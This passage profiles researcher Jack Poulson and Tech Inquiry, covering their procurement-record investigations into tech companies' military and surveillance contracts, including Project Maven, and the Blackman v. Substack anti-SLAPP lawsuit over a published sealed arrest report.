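Poulson also argued that national security officials attacked companies for helping authoritarian governments only when those companies avoided working with the Pentagon. He pointed out that Microsoft had censored Bing for more than a decade yet remained a favoured contractor. He gave several such examples but did not systematically count officials' statements, so his argument is plausible but unproven.

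Tech Inquiry's next report, *Death and Taxes*, documented how technology and defence companies had gained from President Trump's corporate tax cuts and how much federal tax they had avoided. The researchers reviewed more than 1,000 financial filings from 57 listed companies, according to ACRE.

### Maven after Google

The group's best-known findings are in *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (2021), for which Poulson added official data on subcontractors and so found companies that his earlier method could not detect. One was smileML, which made a phone game in which players imitate emojis and used it to train software that recognises emotions. smileML received $235,000 as a subcontractor to BAE Systems on a surveillance project for US Special Operations Command. The description of the main contract didn't mention smileML or its products.

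The report also showed what had happened to Project Maven. Google's main contractor there had been ECS Federal, and Poulson pieced together descriptions to identify three Maven-related ECS contracts, codenamed Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. For example, one Kubera subcontractor was to integrate "Maven appliances" into something called SC2S. Poulson searched his database for that abbreviation and found an unrelated fighter-jet contract that spelled it out as an Amazon cloud service for secret data.

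He listed 33 companies with payments dated from 2018 to 2021. The amounts add up to about $198 million, and four companies received half of it:

| Company | Amount | Work described in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | Machine learning for drone video and wide-area surveillance images |
| Clarifai | $25.2 million | Facial recognition, drone video, satellite images |
| Palantir | $24.2 million | Software licences |
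| Amazon Web Services | $19.2 million | Detecting objects in video, forecasting for Covid-19 relief |

Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD* also counted three ECS contracts for AI research and development, worth more than $364 million in total. Poulson's list therefore covers a large part of the money but not all of it. The list omits Google, which the Pentagon had confirmed worked under ECS, but includes Carahsoft, a reseller that supplies Google products and delivered an algorithm for detecting objects. A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't involved. Some of the listed work, such as software for spotting wildfires, had little to do with targeting.

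Poulson's evidence was weaker when he drew attention to organisations that appeared on the same contract. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a think tank that had worked with The New York Times and BuzzFeed News, sold data to the Defense Intelligence Agency under the same contract as X-Mode Social, a broker that had taken location data from a Muslim prayer app. The think tank said it had never heard of X-Mode, and Poulson said he was not claiming any direct relationship. In another case, the Fund for the City of New York turned out to have been passing on money for a video project to map the oceans.

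A commentary excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech company involvement in Pentagon's drone program* accused "an entire industry" of civil society groups of whitewashing surveillance. The contracts don't support such a broad charge, since subcontractors may have nothing in common except a customer.

### Google's cloud at the border

One FOIA request led to a direct conflict with Google. Poulson obtained the statement of work for a contract between US Customs and Border Protection and Thundercat Technology, a government technology reseller. Under the contract, Google Cloud's AI would process thermal images from Anduril's unmanned surveillance towers on the border with Mexico. The Intercept published the story in October 2020.

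Poulson told Maaser that this "pretty well contradicts" what Google had said it would and would not do at the border. By his account, the head of Google Cloud then flatly denied the document's contents. A statement of work is strong evidence of a plan, and this one listed the product, the data and the purpose. It doesn't prove that anyone carried out the plan, so the denial could be true if Thundercat changed its plans or never reached that stage. Checking this would require records of how the agency used its Google account, which procurement data don't include.

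The case led Poulson to ask what could hold a cloud company to account if a denial was enough to end the matter, even when a government document contradicted it. He could think of little besides employees leaking internal messages.

### What the records leave out

Some of the largest contracts are secret. The CIA's cloud agreement with Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM is worth up to several billion dollars and does not appear in public procurement records. A $10 billion award from the National Security Agency to Amazon became public only because Microsoft formally protested it.

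In *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, Poulson reported that the Pentagon had deleted public data on roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including the $142 million Pavement contract, about three years after he wrote about them. A defence official gave a legal justification for the deletion. Anyone repeating his research from the official website would miss one of the three Maven contracts he reported on, so researchers have good reason to keep private copies.

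The descriptions that remain are often vague. "Cloud computing", for example, can cover anything from storing payroll files to recognising faces. The Independent's *New report alleges deep co-operation between Microsoft, Google, Amazon and US military* quoted Poulson as saying that the descriptions tend to look "very vanilla and mundane", and that only the full contract shows how a company would adapt its product.

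Totals need the same caution. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper from Brown University's Costs of War project, cites Tech Inquiry's estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company won about $28 billion in military and intelligence contracts from 2018 to 2022. Microsoft's share was $13.5 billion, or $2.7 billion a year, at least five times what the procurement blogger had found. Reseller contracts may explain some of the gap. So would any contract ceilings counted in the estimate, since the government may never spend up to them. According to Common Dreams, the paper argues that the true figure is probably much higher because so many large contracts are classified. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

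### Cloud services and the case for military work

Poulson argues that cloud companies design and advertise particular tools for military customers, so selling cloud computing to an army is not like "selling them a pile of steel". He sat in on Amazon webinars that, he said, marketed facial and emotion recognition directly to intelligence agencies, even though the resulting contract might mention only cloud services. Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models to the government, and Poulson argued in *Your AI is Your Rifle* that this gives OpenAI income and "plausible deniability" about controversial uses.

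The argument works well for a tool built or marketed for surveillance. It is harder to apply to ordinary storage and computing power, which the same army might use for hospitals, and Poulson has not said where he would set the limit.

Poulson came to regret his silence during the Maven protests, and he thinks employees should have a say in whether their company does weapons work. He told Maaser that opposition to war was too narrow a frame, because military technology tends to move on to border agencies and then to city police. Tech Inquiry's members favour restrictions on military technology, but he has tried to make its reports more neutral. He told ACRE's profiler that with an interesting finding, "You can just state the facts, and that's enough." The 2020 study fell short of that standard by bringing up IBM's sales to Nazi Germany.

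The opposing view is that democracies need these companies for their defence. Joyner (2019), in *The Pentagon Is Flubbing Its Pitch to Silicon Valley*, cited the defence analyst Frank Hoffman, who warned that "techno-moralists" endanger Americans when they keep the military from making its weapons more accurate. Joyner expected such appeals to fail unless Pentagon leaders also listened to the industry. Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens argues that investment in military technology deters unnecessary wars, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Others point to China's progress and the role of drones and software in Ukraine.

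Poulson's research doesn't refute this, because he showed that most large technology companies were already working with the military, whereas Hoffman was asking what would happen if they refused. Maven is a small test of that question. Google left, other companies did the work, and by 2026 the Pentagon had deployed Palantir's Maven system across the department and promised it long-term funding. Google's refusal evidently did the military little lasting harm. It also did little to stop the programme, which counts against the hope that employees can prevent such work one company at a time.

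Michael Brown, then director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that people worried about weapons should express their concerns "at the ballot box" while companies support the government. That is reasonable in a democracy if voters can find out what the government is buying. The plan to use Google's AI at the border became public because Poulson requested a copy of the contract, which he could do only because the purchase was unclassified.

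### Arms sales and the wider map

The market that Tech Inquiry tracks has grown quickly. The Bulletin found that nine AI companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their Pentagon work in the last financial year, and that their spending on defence lobbying had risen from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade.

Poulson now also curates contract records from more than 30 US-allied countries, according to *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*, Disruption Network Institute's description of his research fellowship. He is linking purchases to individual US military bases, embassies, federal prisons and offices of agencies such as the FBI, and placing them on a map. He adds leaked diplomatic cables, press reports and ambassadors' business connections so that readers can see whom an unfamiliar contractor works for.

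The newest part of the project covers major military hardware and international arms sales, with particular attention to autonomous weapons. It is at an early stage, and Poulson is tagging the arms sales by hand.

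## Newsletter reporting and the lawsuit over a sealed arrest report, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Poulson began writing All-Source Intelligence, a Substack newsletter about companies that build surveillance tools and weapons for military and intelligence agencies. He published roughly once a week, and by October 2024 he had more than 3,000 subscribers. One of his 2023 articles led to a $25 million lawsuit against him and Tech Inquiry.

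### All-Source Intelligence

Many of Poulson's newsletter articles start from procurement records, as Tech Inquiry's studies do, but the newsletter lets him report a single purchase within days. On 20 June 2025 he reported, from a newly public contract summary, that the US Army's Fort Bragg and 1st Special Forces Command had begun licensing facial recognition from Clearview AI, a New York company. Four days later he reported that Clearview had signed year-long contracts with two sectors of the US Border Patrol, Spokane and Yuma. He called these Clearview's first direct contracts with the agency, a distinction that matters because agencies often buy through resellers. Contract summaries are good evidence of a purchase, but they don't show whose faces the soldiers or agents were looking for.

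His reporting on Gaza relied less on contracts. In May 2025 he covered Safe Reach Solutions, a secretive contractor that ran a checkpoint there. The company had reportedly grown out of work that Philip Reilly, a former CIA special activities chief, did at Orbis, a private intelligence firm. In June he wrote about the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a US-backed group that distributed food outside the United Nations aid system. He had a document showing that the humanitarian bureau of USAID, the US government's aid agency, had encouraged departing staff to apply for jobs at the foundation, though the document does not show whether anyone did. On 3 July he and Jessica Le Masurier published "Blood for Food", an investigation with the broadcaster France 24 into American "soldier-spies" who were sidelining the UN's aid work.

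He has also written with Lee Fang, an independent journalist. In May 2025 they reported that the National Endowment for Democracy, a US-funded body that supports political groups abroad, had resumed funding them covertly, citing a "duty of care". Poulson had tried to keep Tech Inquiry's reports neutral, but he is less restrained in the newsletter, as the term "soldier-spies" suggests.

### Premise Data and the arrest report

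Poulson wrote repeatedly about Premise Data, which paid gig workers to gather information through an app. He reported that it had received tens of millions of dollars for Defense Department work and had gathered intelligence for US special operations forces. Some of this was already known from The Wall Street Journal's coverage of the company's military work. Poulson also used court records. Premise had sued several former employees who blew the whistle on it, and its chief executive, Maury Blackman, had confirmed in a public filing that it worked with US defence and intelligence agencies.

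San Francisco police had arrested Blackman in December 2021 on suspicion of felony domestic violence. Prosecutors did not charge him with that offence, and the arrest led to no conviction. According to Gazetteer SF's *A former tech CEO is on a crusade*, he told the court that he had faced other charges, later dismissed, but it is unclear what they were because the records are sealed. In February 2022 a judge sealed the arrest and ticked a box that "deemed" it not to have occurred.

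The police were slow to carry out the order. Poulson's lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, set out what happened to the report. According to Greene and Noble (2025), in *Brief of Defendant and Respondent Jack Poulson*, the main dates were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February 2022 | A judge orders the arrest sealed |
| 17 May 2022 | Police release the report to a member of the public who requested it |
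| 15 October 2022 | The police records unit receives the sealing order |
| 14 December 2022 | The unit seals its records of the arrest |
| Early September 2023 | A confidential source sends Poulson a copy |
| 14 September 2023 | Poulson publishes |

California law requires police to stamp a sealed report with a warning not to release it, but Poulson's copy had no stamp. He received the report unsolicited through the messaging app Signal, soon after publishing another article about Blackman and Premise. When he phoned the police records unit, it confirmed the details he planned to use and did not mention a seal. He then published an article about the arrest with a link to the report. He considered the arrest relevant because he had recently reported on Premise's classified work for US government agencies, and because the dispute with the former employees had raised questions about Blackman's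 ethics. In November 2023, for a further article, he asked US Special Operations Command whether the arrest broke any Defense Department rules for holding a security clearance. Blackman said he held a clearance as chief executive.

### The city attorney's letter and the suit

In September 2024 Blackman's lawyer, David Marek, threatened to sue unless Poulson deleted the report and the articles about it. The San Francisco city attorney's office then wrote to Substack and Poulson. In a letter dated 3 October, Deputy City Attorney Jennifer Choi told Poulson to remove details of the report and not to publish them again. She cited a state law that sets a fine of $500 to $2,500 for sharing information about a sealed arrest, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *City attorney tells journalist to unpublish articles about arrest report*.

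The law applies to everyone, not just officials. Once a judge had sealed an arrest report, even a victim or witness who described the arrest could break the law, as the First Amendment Coalition's *FIRE, FAC win settlement over California law* (2026) notes. The city never took Poulson to court.

On the same day as the letter, Blackman filed suit as "John Doe" against Poulson, Tech Inquiry, Substack and Amazon Web Services, which hosted Substack's site. His 15 claims included defamation, negligence, invasion of privacy and interference with business relationships. Besides the money, he wanted a court order to remove every web page that mentioned the report. By then the original article had been online for more than a year. In December a judge refused to let him stay anonymous, partly because details of the arrest were already public, and he continued under his own name.

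### The anti-SLAPP motion

All four defendants asked the San Francisco Superior Court to strike the suit under California's anti-SLAPP law. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit that can silence a critic through legal costs even if the plaintiff would lose at trial. A judge decides an anti-SLAPP motion early in the case, in two steps.

The defendants first had to show that the claims arose from protected speech, which includes public statements on matters of public interest. Judge Christine Van Aken found that Poulson's articles qualified. In her tentative ruling, excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), she noted that he was writing in a public newsletter about the head of a company he already covered. Blackman brought many kinds of claims, but all of them concerned the posts and their effects on him.

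Blackman argued that the motion should fail at this point. The anti-SLAPP law does not protect conduct that is illegal as a matter of law, and he said that publishing a sealed report was illegal. Poulson's lawyers replied that this exception applies only to crimes, and that the section on sealed arrests carries only a civil fine. They also argued that the First Amendment protected the publication, so it could not be illegal as a matter of law. Van Aken rejected Blackman's argument.

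In the second step, the plaintiff has to show that his claims have at least minimal merit, and the judge accepts the evidence in his favour as true. Blackman had submitted a declaration describing financial and other harm, but the defendants had a constitutional defence that would succeed even if everything he said about the harm was true.

The defence came from *The Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. Under that decision, a state can't punish the publication of information if it is true, lawfully obtained and of public significance, unless it needs to do so for an interest "of the highest order". Here is how that applied to Poulson:

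- **Truth:** He accurately reported what the police had written and did not say that Blackman had been convicted. (Whether the allegation behind the arrest was correct is a separate question, which the court did not have to decide.)
- **Lawful source:** The police had released the report without restriction, and Poulson received it unasked.
- **Public significance:** Van Aken wrote that courts had already treated the "character and trustworthiness" of business people as publicly significant. Blackman also ran a government contractor.
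- **State interest:** In *The Florida Star*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a government which releases private information by mistake has better ways to protect it than punishing the press. San Francisco's police had made much the same mistake.

Van Aken struck the entire suit on 14 February 2025. According to EFF, she found no evidence that the defendants knew about the seal before Poulson reported on the arrest.

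### Privacy against publication

*Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO's Meritless Lawsuit* (Noble, 2026) described the case as an attempt by the rich and powerful to silence negative reporting. That description understates Blackman's privacy argument. Sealing is meant to keep an arrest without a conviction from following someone for life, and putting the police report on the open web defeats that purpose. Blackman argued that the sealing order and his right to privacy under California's constitution should therefore prevail. He also said he had told the defendants about the order after the first article came out. Poulson's ignorance of the seal is therefore a good excuse for publishing the report but not for keeping it online.

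The arrest also had no direct connection with Premise's contracts. The best argument for reporting it is Blackman's security clearance, because the US government considers criminal conduct when deciding who may hold one. That is a better reason to write about the arrest than to post the whole police report. Poulson seems to have recognised part of the problem, since in later reporting he redacted the names and house numbers of the alleged victim and the person who complained to police.

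Still, the courts had good reason not to weigh privacy against news value line by line. If they did, a journalist would have to guess before publishing how a judge would rule, and a wrong guess could be ruinous when the claim is for $25 million. The police could easily have protected Blackman's privacy by checking for a sealing order before they released the report.

### The appeal

Blackman appealed, and on 29 September 2026 California's First District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal and the award of legal fees (*Blackman v. Substack*, case A173244). The decision is certified for publication, so other California courts can rely on it as precedent.

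The court also counted the newsletter as a news publication under laws that exempt journalists from certain limits on receiving criminal records (Gougherty, 2026, *California court protects journalist's reporting on sealed arrest record in Substack case*). This matters for other people who publish without a newspaper behind them. Substack and Tech Inquiry also had a defence in Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what others write on them. The court found that both had served as neutral conduits for Poulson's work.

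The judges did not unseal Blackman's records or strike down the sealing law. They relied on the fact that the police had released the report and that Poulson had obtained it lawfully. A reporter who persuaded an officer to hand over a sealed file would have a harder case.

In November 2024, two free-speech groups and the legal commentator Eugene Volokh challenged the law itself. State and city officials agreed not to enforce it against the plaintiffs while the case was pending, and did not try to defend it. A June 2026 settlement protects journalists and advocates who reported on Blackman's arrest from civil fines, but the law remains in force, so another city attorney could send someone else a similar letter.

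### The cost to a small organisation

A defendant who wins an anti-SLAPP motion is entitled to legal fees from the plaintiff. On 29 July 2025 Van Aken awarded $145,362.42 to Poulson and $40,280 to Tech Inquiry, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *John Doe vs. Substack, Inc* (2025). Substack received $211,102.50 in fees and $14,706.60 in costs, and Amazon did not ask for any. Van Aken thought the case justified far more hours than a typical anti-SLAPP motion, because it was complex and Blackman valued it in the millions.

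These are large sums for a group that in 2021 had only just raised enough to pay for one part-time job. About 67 donors giving $50 a month would need a year to cover Tech Inquiry's fees, and covering Poulson's as well would take more than 300. The awards did not include the cost of opposing Blackman's requests for an emergency order against the defendants and for permission to sue anonymously, because Van Aken ruled that it was not recoverable under the anti-SLAPP law. The appeal court upheld the awards almost two years after Blackman sued.

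Poulson and Tech Inquiry were also lucky in where the case took place and who supported them. California's anti-SLAPP law makes fee awards mandatory, while some states have no such law. EFF represented Poulson, and Substack hired a large law firm for its own defence. Substack acknowledged in *A CEO tried to bully a journalist into silence. He failed* (2026) that the prospect of legal bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars can make journalists' work impossible, even when the First Amendment fully protects it.

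Tech Inquiry could use Section 230 only because the court treated it as a host for Poulson's writing. It would not have that defence for studies it writes itself, so it would depend much more on getting its facts right. Those studies link hundreds of contracts to named companies, often by matching inconsistent records, and a wrong match could give a company a stronger case than Blackman had.
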